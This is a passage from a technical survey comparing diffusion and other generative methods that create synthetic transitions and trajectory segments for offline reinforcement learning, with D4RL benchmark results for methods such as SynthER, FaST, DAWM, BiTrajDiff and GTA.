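| Training data | Marginal | Correlation | TD3+BC | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| real | | | 44.8 | 43.5 |
| diffusion (SynthER) | 0.989 | 0.998 | 45.9 | 46.6 |
| autoencoder (TVAE) | 0.942 | 0.979 | 27.1 | 15.2 |
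| GAN (CTGAN) | 0.959 | 0.981 | 24.3 | 15.9 |

The learners did about as well on diffusion samples as on real data, and far worse on samples from TVAE and CTGAN. The statistical scores barely reflect this gap. TVAE's correlation score is only 0.019 below that of diffusion, yet IQL lost two-thirds of its return when trained on TVAE samples. CTGAN beat TVAE on both statistical scores, but its samples led to a lower TD3+BC return.

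Both scores can miss a broken link between action and outcome. Suppose a cart's position s has a standard deviation of 1, its push a has a standard deviation of 0.1 and is independent of s, and s' = s + a. A faulty generator copies the pairs (s, s') correctly but attaches a random push to each. Every column keeps its distribution, so the marginal score is 1. Only the correlation between a and s' changes, from about 0.1 to 0, so the correlation score is 0.95 for that pair and 0.983 for the whole table. The generated actions are unrelated to the next positions, yet the table's correlation score is still higher than TVAE's on HalfCheetah. According to SDMetrics, the score ignores the slope of a trend and cannot capture relations among three or more columns, and s' = s + a is such a relation.

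The comparison is strong evidence against using these two table generators unchanged, but weaker evidence against autoencoders in general. Lu and colleagues searched 30 hyperparameter settings for each generator, but only up to four layers of 512 units, much smaller than their own denoiser. They also did not test a conditional autoencoder like those in HIPODE, which infers the action from both states. The ranking does agree with results from other fields. *Context-Conditioned Generative Models Enable Subnational Refinement of Sparse Humanitarian Surveys* (2026), which uses TVAE and CTGAN as baselines for household survey data, notes that diffusion models for tables have higher reported fidelity than either on standard benchmarks.

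### Small datasets, larger networks and images

SynthER helped most where real data were scarce. Lu and colleagues cut three Walker2d datasets to between about 20,000 and 200,000 transitions and generated 5 million from each reduced set. TD3+BC and IQL both improved substantially on all three. The gains were much larger than those from adding random noise to the recorded states, a common form of augmentation. That noise breaks the link between s, a and s', which the diffusion model has to learn.

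However, these small datasets were easier than most real ones. Agents nearly recovered their original scores from 3 percent of the medium-expert data, but Lu and colleagues drew those 60,000 transitions uniformly from all 2 million, so the sample included some from nearly every region that the full dataset covered. A robotics team with 60,000 transitions would more likely have a few dozen complete episodes that miss whole regions.

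Lu and colleagues also trained TD3+BC with larger batches and with policy and value networks that had about six times as many parameters. On real data, this raised the average score over twelve locomotion datasets only from 59.0 to 59.5. On synthetic data, the larger networks averaged 65.9. Over half of that advantage came from the medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker2d, two of the smallest datasets, so synthetic data may have helped mainly by keeping the larger networks from overfitting. Larger networks did not improve IQL or EDAC, an algorithm that trains a group of value networks and uses their disagreement to keep value estimates low.

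For images, SynthER generates compressed features instead of pixels. Lu and colleagues first trained DrQ+BC, an image-based relative of TD3+BC, on the real data. They then froze the layers that compress each image into 50 numbers for the actor and 50 for the critic. A synthetic transition contains both sets of features for each of its two states, plus the action and reward, or 207 numbers in total for a simulated cheetah. Finally, they trained the last layers of the actor and critic again on these transitions.

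On eight datasets of 100,000 transitions each, the average return rose from 51.7 to 56.5. The two expert datasets account for about 85 percent of the gain, and three of the other six scores fell slightly. Part of the improvement could come from the second round of training rather than the synthetic data, and only a run on real features could settle this. Returns depended heavily on the choice of features. On the cheetah's expert data, they were 52.3 with both sets of features, 43.5 with the actor's alone and 16.0 with the critic's alone. Lu and colleagues suspect that features from an autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct images rather than control a robot, would do even worse.

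In *Synthetic Data Is Sufficient for Zero-Shot Visual Generalization from Offline Data*, Güzel, Bogunovic and Parker-Holder (2025) altered the recorded images to add visual variety, then used a diffusion model to generate more data in the compressed space. Policies trained this way did better in unfamiliar visual settings, including Procgen, a set of video games with discrete actions.

### Full datasets in 2023 and 2026

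When the real dataset is already large, replacing it with synthetic data changes scores little. Across twelve locomotion datasets, Lu and colleagues found that the average score rose from 59.0 to 60.0 for TD3+BC and from 62.1 to 63.7 for IQL, but fell from 92.9 to 92.6 for EDAC. Three-quarters of the TD3+BC gain came from the three random datasets, where scores are very low anyway.

Scores on Maze2d rose more, from 62.0 to 65.1 for TD3+BC, from 40.9 to 45.6 for IQL, and from 82.6 to 102.9 for EDAC. But the standard deviation for TD3+BC across training runs averaged almost 30 points, and most of EDAC's gain came from one maze. On AntMaze, synthetic data raised TD3+BC's score from 70.8 to 88.9 in the smallest maze. In the medium and large mazes, TD3+BC scored close to zero with either the original or the synthetic data.

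*FaST* independently reran SynthER with its published settings in November 2026. The table shows averages over the nine locomotion datasets that both papers used, excluding the random tier.

| Tests by | Learner | Real data | SynthER | FaST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | TD3+BC | 76.4 | 76.7 | |
| Lu and colleagues | IQL | 79.8 | 81.7 | |
| *FaST* | TD3+BC | 75.4 | 73.6 | 73.7 |
| *FaST* | IQL | 75.1 | 76.2 | 79.5 |

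In the rerun, SynthER was about 2 points worse than real data under TD3+BC and 1 point better under IQL. The rerun therefore did not reproduce the small average gain reported in 2023 for TD3+BC, although SynthER and real data still performed roughly equally. It did not reproduce IQL's improvement on the mazes either, where IQL averaged 43.6 with SynthER and 45.0 with real data.

Most of the TD3+BC loss came from HalfCheetah's medium-expert dataset, where the score dropped from 88.6 to 77.0, far more than the variation between runs. Lu and colleagues had reported a smaller drop for TD3+BC on this dataset, from 90.8 to 87.2, and a drop of over 10 points for EDAC. IQL lost less than 2 points in both papers. The rerun replaced 2 million real transitions with 1 million synthetic ones, and the smaller number may explain part of the loss. With FaST's own samples, also limited to 1 million, TD3+BC's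 score fell to 82.0 on the same dataset.

The two papers differ in other ways too. Lu and colleagues used 5 million samples, measured performance at the end of training and took their real-data scores from a public software library. *FaST* trained every agent under one protocol and averaged the last 20 of 40 evaluations, which reduces the effect of chance variation at the end of training. It also generated three separate datasets per setting, which showed how much results can depend on the generator's random seed. On Walker2d's medium data, IQL with SynthER averaged 69.3, and the standard deviation between generated datasets was 19.1. A user who trains one generator and draws one dataset could get a score well above or below the published average.

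### FaST: a separate model for each part

FaST replaces the single diffusion model with five simpler ones. By the chain rule of probability, any distribution over transitions can be written as

p(s, a, s', r, d) = p(s) · p(a | s) · p(s' | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s') · p(d | s, a, s', r)

This is an identity and assumes nothing about the environment. The assumptions come in with the choice of model for each factor.

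To model p(s), FaST replaces each state coordinate with its rank among the training values and maps the ranks to a bell-shaped distribution. It then draws the coordinates one at a time, positions before velocities, each from a mixture of 15 Gaussians that depends on the coordinates already drawn. Finally, it reverses the transformation, which keeps each coordinate within the range of the real data, although a combination of coordinates can still be unrealistic.

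Actions come from a similar mixture, with a transformation that keeps each torque within the motor's limits. To predict the next state, FaST averages the changes that seven networks predict. A small network predicts the reward, and 50 randomized decision trees predict the termination flag. Trees suit this task because the simulator ends an episode when a quantity such as the robot's height crosses a fixed threshold. FaST sets the cutoff on the trees' output so that terminations are as frequent as in the real data.

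Across the 18 combinations of locomotion dataset and learner, FaST scored 1.7 points higher than SynthER on average. Half of the total difference came from one combination, IQL on Hopper's medium-expert data, so the result is best read as a tie.

FaST sampled 93 times as fast as SynthER, generating a million transitions in 18.6 seconds on the same graphics processor, compared with 1,736 seconds. It took longer to train, at 129 minutes compared with 43. SynthER therefore finishes first for a million transitions, after about 71 minutes in total, and FaST is faster overall only beyond roughly 3 million. FaST's sampling advantage also depends on SynthER using 255 denoiser evaluations. Karras and colleagues generated good small images with 35, and if that number sufficed for transitions, the advantage would shrink to about 13-fold.

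Speed matters more when a user generates many candidates and keeps only a few. With the separate action model, the user can also sample several actions for a fixed state and keep the best one. A joint diffusion model can only approximate this.

### Whether small tuples need diffusion

Diffusion does not seem to be necessary for the transitions in these tests, since mixtures of Gaussians and ordinary regression networks did as well. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, FaST's samples gave scores of 44.5 for TD3+BC and 45.3 for IQL, compared with 27.1 and 15.2 for TVAE's. The protocols differed, but not by enough to explain gaps of 17 and 30 points. TVAE probably failed because it was a poor match for this kind of data, and a more suitable model could close the gap without diffusion.

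The D4RL robots are also an easy case. *FaST* varied the number of Gaussians in the action model on Hopper's medium-replay data and found that the fit hardly improved between one and fifteen. If a single Gaussian describes the actions in a given state almost as well as a mixture, a diffusion model's ability to represent several separate peaks helps little.

FaST also relies on the simulators being nearly deterministic, which SynthER does not. If the same action could take a robot to either side of an obstacle, at −1 or +1, FaST's next-state model would predict the average, 0, which is inside the obstacle. A user could replace that model with a mixture, but would first have to know that the outcomes split. SynthER can learn such a split without anyone specifying it, and it handled 207-number image features with the same network settings. *FaST* makes no claims for images, and it leaves out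 AntMaze because independently generated transitions lack the multi-step coherence that helps there. FaST's strength comes more from how well its models suit the simulators than from their being small, since they have about 15 million parameters on Hopper, more than twice as many as SynthER's default network.

Splitting the transition into stages creates a mismatch between training and sampling, because each stage trains on real inputs but receives synthetic outputs from earlier stages during generation. A slightly unrealistic state can lead to an unsuitable action, and the next-state networks then have to predict from a pair unlike any in their training data. Errors can grow along this chain much as they do in a rollout, although the chain has only five links. FaST limits this growth by keeping states and actions in range and by predicting changes instead of absolute next states. Among the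 locomotion datasets, it fell furthest behind SynthER on Hopper's medium-replay data under TD3+BC, where it scored 52.9, compared with 62.1 for SynthER and 62.4 for real data. The mismatch is a possible cause, but this is not established, because FaST's scores there varied widely between generated datasets, with a standard deviation of 11.5.

Even when the next-state networks receive real inputs, their errors are larger than they first appear. On the same Hopper dataset, they explained 99.5 percent of the variance in s' but only 87.7 percent of the variance in s' − s. The first figure is high mainly because s' is so close to s. The second measures how well the networks predict the change produced by the action and the physics, which a learner needs to tell good actions from bad ones.

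The termination stage has a more specific mismatch. According to *FaST*, a terminal record in the data pairs the last state before the end with a state from after the simulator's reset. The decision trees train on these records, but during generation they receive next states from networks that trained without them. The adjusted cutoff guarantees the right number of terminations overall, but some transitions may be wrongly flagged as terminal.

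A joint diffusion model avoids this chain because it refines all parts of the transition together, so each denoising step can adjust the action and next state to fit each other. It still has a milder version of the problem, because it trains on real records with artificial noise but generates from its own partly denoised outputs. SynthER's sampler adds fresh noise, which gives later steps a chance to correct earlier errors. FaST runs each stage only once, so a bad state stays in the finished record.

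## Generating whole trajectory segments and cutting them into transitions

SynthER and FaST generate each transition independently, so the state where one synthetic transition ends may not be the start of any other. Other methods generate a segment of H consecutive steps in a single pass and then cut it into transitions. Each transition after the first starts in the state where the previous one ended. The generator can also use later rewards when producing earlier steps, for example to favor first steps that lead to a high return. Because it produces all the steps together, it doesn't predict each step from steps it has already finished generating, as a model does in a rollout.

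### The array and its cuts

A segment is an array with one row per time step and one column for each entry of the state, action and reward. For the cart on its track, a segment of three steps might look like this:

| Step | Position s | Push a | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | | |

The program cuts the segment into transitions by taking s, a and r from each row and s' from the row below. This gives (0.50, 0.20, 1.00, 0.70), (0.70, −0.10, 1.00, 0.60) and (0.60, 0.15, 1.00, 0.75). The last row supplies only a next state, so H transitions need H + 1 states.

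The diffusion model works as before, except that the noise covers the whole array. The denoiser is usually a network that relates rows to each other, such as a transformer or one with convolutions along the time axis, so each denoising step can adjust a state to fit the rows before and after it. To make a segment begin at a real state, the program writes that state into the first row at every denoising step. This technique, called inpainting, can also fix the last row, or both ends.

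One-step learners such as TD3+BC and IQL sample the tuples at random and ignore their original order. They benefit from the segment only indirectly, because every next state except the last is also the starting state of another tuple. The learner can therefore update its value estimate for that state instead of relying on an untrained one.

### Diffusion World Model

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion World Model*, used segments without cutting them up. Given a recorded state and action and a target return g, their network predicts several future rewards and states at once:

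p(r₀, s₁, r₁, …, s_{T−1}, r_{T−1} | s₀, a₀, g)

The critic's target then adds up H predicted rewards before it bootstraps:

y = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_{H−1} + γ^H Q(s_H, π(s_H))

With γ = 0.99, the critic's estimate has a weight of 0.99 in a one-step target, 0.93 in a 7-step target and 0.73 in a 31-step target. Targets computed over longer segments therefore depend less on the critic and more on the generator.

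SynthER gives the learner a new dataset, whereas Diffusion World Model starts from one recorded state-action pair and uses the generated future only to compute a target for that pair. It needs no actions after a₀, but the rewards it predicts still depend on what the agent does. They reflect how the behavior policy acts when it obtains the chosen return, not how the target policy would act. Ding and colleagues interpret this as keeping the value estimates conservative, which holds only if the target return is realistic.

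On nine D4RL locomotion datasets, learners scored 44 percent higher with the model than with a one-step dynamics model, and 37.5 percent higher than with a transformer that predicted the future piece by piece. With TD3+BC, returns held up at a horizon of 31 steps, while the one-step model's returns collapsed as its rollouts grew longer. Predicting many steps at once removed most of the damage from long rollouts, but the same algorithms did about as well when trained on real data without any model.

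### Inferring the actions afterwards

Each row of a segment needs an action before the segment can be cut into ordinary transitions. The most direct way to get one is to denoise the actions together with the states and rewards, as GTA and policy-guided diffusion do, so that each denoising step can adjust them to fit one another. But actions are harder to model this way than states are. Li, Shan and colleagues (2024) point out in *DiffStitch* that actions and rewards usually change less smoothly along a trajectory than states do. For example, a robot's joint angles change gradually, but its motor torques can reverse from one step to the next.

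Many methods therefore generate the states first and fill in the actions with an inverse dynamics model, a network that takes s and s' and outputs the action that should connect them. *DAWM* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) adds an inverse dynamics model to Diffusion World Model. Starting from a real state and action, it generates seven further steps of states and rewards, infers the missing actions and trains the learner on each resulting transition with ordinary one-step updates. The table gives average D4RL scores over the nine locomotion datasets.

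| Training data | TD3+BC | IQL |
|---|---|---|
| real | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Diffusion World Model | 67.9 | 63.0 |
| DAWM | 74.2 | 69.0 |

DAWM beat Diffusion World Model with both learners, although one dataset, Hopper medium-replay, accounted for nearly half of the TD3+BC gain. DAWM beat real data only with TD3+BC, and the real-data score of 69.3 is low. Lu and colleagues and *FaST* both reported TD3+BC scores above 75 on the same nine datasets, slightly above DAWM's score.

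Diffusion World Model and DAWM also differ in their targets, since the first uses a multi-step target and the second a one-step target. Li, Han and colleagues cite work by Palenicek, Lutter and Peters in which multi-step targets brought diminishing returns even with a perfect dynamics model. Some of DAWM's advantage may therefore come from its one-step target rather than from having actions. The quantity of data seems to matter less. With an eighth as many segments, TD3+BC scored 73 instead of 69 on Hopper's medium data, 77 instead of 79 on Walker2d's and 44 instead of 47 on HalfCheetah's.

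Longer segments brought no clear benefit either. At horizons of one, three and seven steps, TD3+BC scored 77, 74 and 69 on Hopper's medium data and 76, 73 and 79 on Walker2d. Its score on HalfCheetah hardly changed. This suggests that DAWM works with long segments but does not depend on them.

Another baseline paired real state sequences with actions from an inverse dynamics model, and scored 74.3 with TD3+BC and 81.2 with IQL. These scores suggest that inferring actions adds little error when the states are real. But the baseline also favored the longest recorded trajectories, which tend to have higher returns, so its scores don't isolate the effect of inferring actions.

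### Taking the actions from the target policy

Inferred actions, like denoised ones, mostly follow the behavior policy because the generated states do. In *Diffusion-based Dynamics Models for Long-Horizon Rollout in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2024) tested whether this matters even when the extra data contain no errors. They trained TD3+BC on 5 percent of Hopper's medium-replay data and regularly added real transitions, either from the other 95 percent or from running the current policy in the simulator. Transitions from the current policy helped more than an equal amount from the dataset.

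When a policy chooses the actions in a generated trajectory, it needs each state before it can choose the action there, but that state depends on the earlier actions. A one-step rollout solves this by alternating between the policy and the model. A model that generates all the steps together can't alternate this way, so it needs another method to make the actions follow the policy.

PolyGRAD, from Rigter, Yamada and Posner (2023), in *World Models via Policy-Guided Trajectory Diffusion*, refines both sides at once. It starts with random actions and random states and rewards after a real first state. At each denoising step it:

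1. estimates the clean states and rewards, given the current actions;
2. moves each action a towards what the policy would do in its estimated state s, by adding δ ∇ₐ log π(a | s) and a little noise;
3. removes some noise from the states and rewards.

For a Gaussian policy with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gradient in the second step is (μ − a)/σ². If μ = 0.10, σ = 0.10 and a = 0.30, the gradient is −20, and a step size δ of 0.005 moves the action to 0.20 before noise is added. PolyGRAD tunes δ during training so that the spread of the actions around the policy's mean matches σ.

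This worked on Walker2d as long as σ was at least 0.1. Below that, the generated actions drifted away from the policy's distribution. A likely reason, judging from the formula, is that the gradient at σ = 0.02 is 25 times as steep as at 0.1, so a small error in the step size throws the action far off. TD3+BC is the extreme case, since its policy outputs a single action and the gradient does not exist. Rigter and colleagues designed PolyGRAD for agents that keep collecting real data, and they had to limit the size of policy updates to keep training stable.

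The PolyGRAD paper also tested the assumption behind segment generation, that predicting steps together is more accurate than predicting them one by one. Several models were trained on a million transitions per robot, and their generated actions were replayed in the simulator to measure prediction error. PolyGRAD with ten-step segments had the lowest error on Walker2d. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, a one-step diffusion model applied repeatedly did better, and it tended to be the most accurate model overall. PolyGRAD's errors grew when it was trained on segments of 50 or 200 steps. Compounding error is therefore not a decisive reason to generate segments if the one-step model is accurate enough. PolyGRAD's advantage over the one-step diffusion model was speed, because it runs the denoising process once per segment instead of once per step.

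DyDiff, the method of Zhao and colleagues, keeps the policy and the diffusion model separate and alternates between them. An ordinary one-step model and the target policy first produce a rough rollout from a real state. DyDiff keeps only the rollout's actions, and the diffusion model generates a new sequence of states to match them. The policy then chooses new actions for those states, the diffusion model generates states for the new actions, and this repeats for M rounds. Because DyDiff only needs the policy to output actions, it also works with TD3+BC. In Zhao and colleagues' definition of the final trajectory, however, the last step is choosing new actions, so the states still correspond to the previous round's actions. The mismatch is small only if the states and actions have nearly stopped changing between rounds.

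Their theory gives a condition for settling. Suppose the rough rollout has a state error of at most E, and the diffusion model adds an error of at most e in each round. After k rounds the bound is

e(1 − Cᵏ)/(1 − C) + CᵏE

C is how strongly a change in the states alters the policy's actions, multiplied by how strongly a change in the actions alters the states. With E = 1, e = 0.1 and C = 0.5, the bound falls from 1 to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 over three rounds. If C exceeds 1, the bound grows. C may well exceed 1 for a legged robot close to falling, because a slightly different torque determines whether it stays up.

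Zhao and colleagues also bound the gap between the return in a model and the real return. With R the largest reward, the bound is 2Rγε₁/(1 − γ)² for a one-step model and 2Rε₂/(1 − γ) for a segment model. At γ = 0.99, the first bound is 99 times as large as the second if ε₁ and ε₂ are equal. But ε₁ is the error of a single step, while ε₂ is the largest error at any point in the segment, so it includes any growth of error along the way. The segment model therefore has the better bound only if ε₂ stays small, which experiments have to show. When Zhao and colleagues measured the errors, the one-step model's error overtook the diffusion model's as rollouts grew longer.

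| Learner | Real data | SynthER | DyDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 63.9 | 65.3 | 78.6 |
| CQL | 71.0 | 72.8 | 73.5 |
| Diffusion Q-learning | 81.2 | 82.1 | 82.1 |

These averages over the nine locomotion datasets probably greatly overstate DyDiff's benefit to TD3+BC. Over half of the gain comes from Walker2d's medium-expert data, where the real-data baseline scored 41.9 with a standard deviation of 49.7. In the *DAWM* tests, TD3+BC scored 108 on the same dataset. The lead over SynthER likewise depends on a SynthER score of 8.0 on Walker2d's medium data. With the other two learners, DyDiff and SynthER were almost equal. DyDiff lowered the scores of all three learners on Hopper's medium data. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the rounds of correction move the generated trajectories outside the narrow range of states recorded from a single policy.

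### Working backwards and building bridges

Generation can also run from the end of a segment to its start. ROMI did this one step at a time, and *Learning to Reach Goals via Diffusion* (2023) used ROMI's reverse model to create varied paths into known states. RTDiff (Yang and Wang, 2025) applies diffusion to the whole backward segment and fixes its last state to a recorded one so that, as in ROMI, every path ends in a real state.

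DiffStitch picks a low-return and a high-return trajectory at random and tries to generate a segment that connects the last state of the first to the first state of the second. With too few steps, consecutive states would be too far apart. To estimate the length, a diffusion model first generates a possible continuation of the low-return trajectory, and DiffStitch finds the state in it that is most similar to the first state of the high-return trajectory. If that is the sixth state, DiffStitch makes the segment about six steps long. The diffusion model then fills in the states between the two fixed ends, an inverse dynamics model adds actions, and a third network adds rewards. A forward dynamics model predicts the result of every inferred action, and DiffStitch discards the whole segment if any prediction is too far from the corresponding generated state.

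The length estimate is fragile. It returns a number even when the target is unreachable, and it measures similarity by the angle between state vectors, so a state with every entry doubled counts as a perfect match for the original. If the low-return trajectory ended in a fall, the real episode is over and no bridge from its last state can be correct, so only the final check can catch the error.

### BiTrajDiff: both directions from a middle state

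In *BiTrajDiff*, Qing, Chi and colleagues (2026) argue that generating in one direction mostly reproduces connections already in the data. Their example is a world of two rooms joined by a narrow doorway. The dataset contains paths within each room, including many states near the doorway, but no path through it. RTDiff and a version of SynthER extended to segments both imitated the movements inside each room and rarely crossed between them.

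BiTrajDiff starts from a recorded state, the anchor. One diffusion model generates a future from it, a second generates a past that leads to it, and the two are joined. The default horizon is five states in each direction, counting the anchor in both, so the joined trajectory has nine states and eight transitions. An inverse dynamics model then infers the actions, and a reward model predicts the rewards. From each batch of 512 trajectories, BiTrajDiff selects the 256 that seem least unusual relative to the real data, then keeps the 64 of those with the highest predicted reward.

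In the two-room world, this produced paths through the door, and the trained policy crossed more successfully than with either one-way method. Joining at an anchor is sound in principle because, by the Markov property, any real past that ends in a state can precede any real future that starts there. But the test covered only an open door. If the door had been shut, and the dataset had covered both sides of a thin barrier equally well, the records could have looked almost the same, and a generator that fills the gap would have generated paths through the barrier.

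Qing and colleagues reran all the methods on D4RL in one codebase with five random seeds. The table shows averages over nine locomotion datasets and six mazes.

| Tasks | Learner | Real data | SynthER | RTDiff | DiffStitch | BiTrajDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| locomotion | TD3+BC | 75.1 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 78.2 | 83.5 |
| locomotion | IQL | 79.1 | 82.2 | 80.4 | 79.9 | 85.5 |
| mazes | TD3+BC | 34.5 | 37.9 | 38.0 | 38.8 | 45.6 |
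| mazes | IQL | 51.2 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 50.0 | 69.7 |

BiTrajDiff has the best average in every row, but generating segments doesn't by itself explain this. SynthER, which generates single transitions, matched or beat RTDiff and DiffStitch, which also generate segments, except with TD3+BC in the mazes, where all three were within a point. DiffStitch did not help IQL in the mazes, although it was built for stitching. Even with BiTrajDiff's data, TD3+BC scored below 5 in the medium and large AntMaze tasks.

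Selection explains part of BiTrajDiff's lead. BiTrajDiff keeps one trajectory in eight and conditions its models on a high return, while SynthER imitates the dataset as it is. Removing the reward filter made results consistently worse, and removing both filters made training erratic. On Walker2d's medium-replay data, adding synthetic data equal to 30 to 50 percent of the real data worked well, but adding as much synthetic data as real data made performance highly unstable.

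How much each direction helps depends on the learner. On the three medium datasets, TD3+BC averaged 63.6 with real data, 65.6 with forward segments, 71.9 with backward segments and 72.0 with both joined. IQL averaged 64.3, 65.5, 69.3 and 72.1. Backward generation produced most of the gain for both learners, and joining the two halves clearly helped only IQL. But RTDiff, which also generates backwards, averaged 65.8 with TD3+BC on the same datasets, so details such as filtering and network design apparently matter as much as direction.

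The clearest support for joining comes from OGBench, a newer benchmark with datasets meant to test stitching. On a large AntMaze dataset of this kind, IQL scored 26.2 with real data, 31.1 with SynthER, 35.0 with DiffStitch and 64 with BiTrajDiff.

### Smooth segments with impossible steps

A segment can look smooth and still contain a step that is impossible in the environment. Suppose the cart's motor can push by at most 0.25, and a bridge has to lead from 0.20 to 0.90, which takes at least three steps. If the bridge's length is estimated at two steps, the diffusion model may place the middle state at 0.55, which looks like steady movement. The inverse dynamics model was trained only on pushes up to 0.25, so it is likely to output about 0.25. The resulting tuple, (0.20, 0.25, r, 0.55), contains a legal action and two ordinary positions, but the real cart would have reached only 0.45.

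The training loss averages over the segment, so it does little to prevent a few impossible steps. One step that is off by 0.10 adds about as much squared error to an eight-step segment as eight steps that are each off by 0.035. Qing and colleagues' measure of dynamics error has the same problem because it sums over the trajectory. BiTrajDiff's segments differed more from the recorded ones than one-way segments did and were about as accurate by that measure, but they could still contain a few impossible steps.

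Unrealistic transitions are most likely where segments join. DiffStitch's bridges cross regions where the dataset may hold no transitions, and the forward model used to check them was trained on the same dataset. BiTrajDiff joins its two halves at a real state, but they fit only if that state records everything relevant. If it includes a ball's position but not its velocity, the ball can reach that state rolling left and be rolling right one step later.

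Even when both states are possible, the action inferred from them can be wrong. When the cart is already pressed against a wall, pushes of 0.05 and 0.25 both leave it where it is, so the agent could have chosen either one. If the reward penalizes effort, a wrong action also makes the inferred reward wrong. Episode endings cause a different error. PolyGRAD predicts whether a state is terminal, but the transitions that DAWM and BiTrajDiff assemble have no termination flag, so a generated fall counts as non-terminal, as in HIPODE.

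Qing and colleagues tested for the effect of such mismatches by training IQL and TD3+BC with targets that sum n rewards before bootstrapping. Scores fell as n grew, which they attribute partly to the noise of long targets and partly to accumulated errors from the inverse dynamics model. Multi-step targets make real use of the order within a segment, but they also bring the errors of several inferred actions into a single update.

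## Steering generation towards high returns or the current policy

A generator that accurately reproduces its dataset also reproduces the skill level of the policy that collected it. On HalfCheetah's medium data, *GTA* reports an average true reward of 4.77 per step for the recorded transitions and 4.78 for SynthER's. Agents trained on the recorded data, on SynthER's samples or on FaST's all score about 48 there, about half an expert's score. Researchers therefore steer the generator, either towards transitions with high returns or towards the actions that the current target policy would take. They usually do this with guidance, which changes the denoising steps to make outputs with a chosen property more likely.

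### Classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance

Let y be the property, such as a return of 100. By Bayes' rule, p(x | y) is proportional to p(x) p(y | x). Taking logarithms and gradients gives the score of the examples that have the property:

∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x)

An ordinary denoiser already supplies the first term on the right. Classifier guidance trains a second network to predict y from a noisy x and adds its gradient with a weight λ:

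guided score = ∇ log p(x; σ) + λ ∇ log p(y | x; σ)

With λ = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and a larger λ favors the property more strongly.

Classifier-free guidance needs no second network. The denoiser receives y as an extra input, and training blanks it out for a random share of the examples, a quarter of them in GTA. The same network thus learns to denoise with and without the condition. During sampling, the program combines the two outputs:

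guided output = (1 + w) D(x; σ, y) − w D(x; σ)

Suppose the denoiser predicts a running speed of 1.0 without the condition and 1.2 with it. With w = 2, the value GTA uses throughout, the guided output is 3 × 1.2 − 2 × 1.0 = 1.6, an extrapolation beyond both predictions.

The formula is meant to produce samples from a distribution proportional to p(x) p(y | x)^(1+w). If recorded speeds follow a standard normal distribution and the return equals the speed plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, requesting a return of 2 gives an average speed of 1.0 when w = 0 and 1.5 when w = 2. Half of the samples at w = 2 therefore exceed 1.5, while only 7 percent of the recorded speeds do. Real samplers only approximate this distribution, because adding noise to a product of two densities does not give the product of their noisy versions.

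### Asking single transitions for a higher return

The simplest way to steer is to train a conditional generator and then request a higher return than the data contain. *Goal-Conditioned Data Augmentation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Boulet, 2024) does this with single transitions. Its method, GODA, labels each recorded transition with its return-to-go, the sum of rewards from that step to the end of the episode. The label also includes the step number, because less reward remains to be collected late in an episode. To generate, GODA takes labels from the best trajectories and multiplies the returns by a factor, which *FaST* gives as 1.1 for D4RL. The network may therefore receive a return larger than any it trained on, although GODA does not extrapolate between two outputs.

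On Walker2d, GODA's transitions had a higher true reward than SynthER's (3.5 vs. 2.5 on medium-replay data and 3.7 vs. 3.4 on medium data). Their dynamics error was slightly lower on medium-replay data and the same on medium data. GODA also uses a different network, so the comparison does not show that conditioning itself made the transitions more accurate.

On the twelve locomotion datasets that Lu and colleagues used, IQL averaged 66.2 and TD3+BC 62.4 with GODA, each about 2.5 points higher than with SynthER. The gains were larger in Maze2D, where IQL's average was 27 points higher than with real data alone. SynthER's learners trained only on synthetic data, while GODA's also trained on real data because Huang and colleagues expected the focus on high rewards to reduce diversity. In simulated traffic-light control on street grids from Jinan and Hangzhou, GODA shortened average travel times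 by at most about 3 percent compared with real data alone.

Steering did not turn mediocre data into expert data. On HalfCheetah, IQL scored 50.4 with the medium dataset augmented by GODA and 94.6 with the unaugmented medium-expert dataset. Huang and colleagues conclude that the method amplifies good behavior already in a dataset but cannot create expert behavior.

### GTA: partial noise and an amplified return

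GTA keeps the generator closer to real experience by editing recorded segments instead of starting from pure noise:

1. It takes a recorded segment, 32 or 128 steps long in the locomotion tasks, and computes the discounted return y from the segment's first step to the end of the episode.
2. It adds noise up to a fraction μ of the full noise schedule. A small μ leaves the segment mostly intact, and μ = 1 erases it.
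3. It removes the noise with classifier-free guidance, using α × y as the condition. With α = 1.3, the request is for a return 30 percent above the segment's own.

Tying the requested return to the segment's own return mattered a great deal. *GTA* compared three kinds of condition on HalfCheetah's medium data and used the simulator to check the results. The true reward is the reward the simulator assigns to the generated state and action. Novelty is the distance from a generated state-action pair to the nearest recorded one, and dynamics error is the mean squared difference between the generated next state and the simulator's.

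| Condition | True reward | Novelty | Dynamics error (× 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.84 | 1.42 | 0.91 |
| the same high return for every segment | 4.89 | 1.41 | 4.88 |
| the segment's own return × α | 6.08 | 1.58 | 0.85 |

A fixed high return can contradict what remains of a poor segment after partial noising, such as one in which a robot stumbles. Using a fixed high return made the dynamics error five times as high and added almost no reward. Forcing the rewards directly worked even worse. When *GTA* overwrote each reward with 1.3 times its recorded value during denoising, the dynamics error was 8.51 instead of 0.92, and the true reward was also lower.

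The next table shows how TD3+BC's score on the same dataset depended on μ and α. With real data alone it scored about 48.

| Noise fraction μ | α = 1.1 | α = 1.3 | α = 1.5 | α = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.6 | 48.5 | 48.6 | 48.9 |
| 0.25 | 48.6 | 49.5 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 54 | 57 to 58 | 58 | 53 to 54 |

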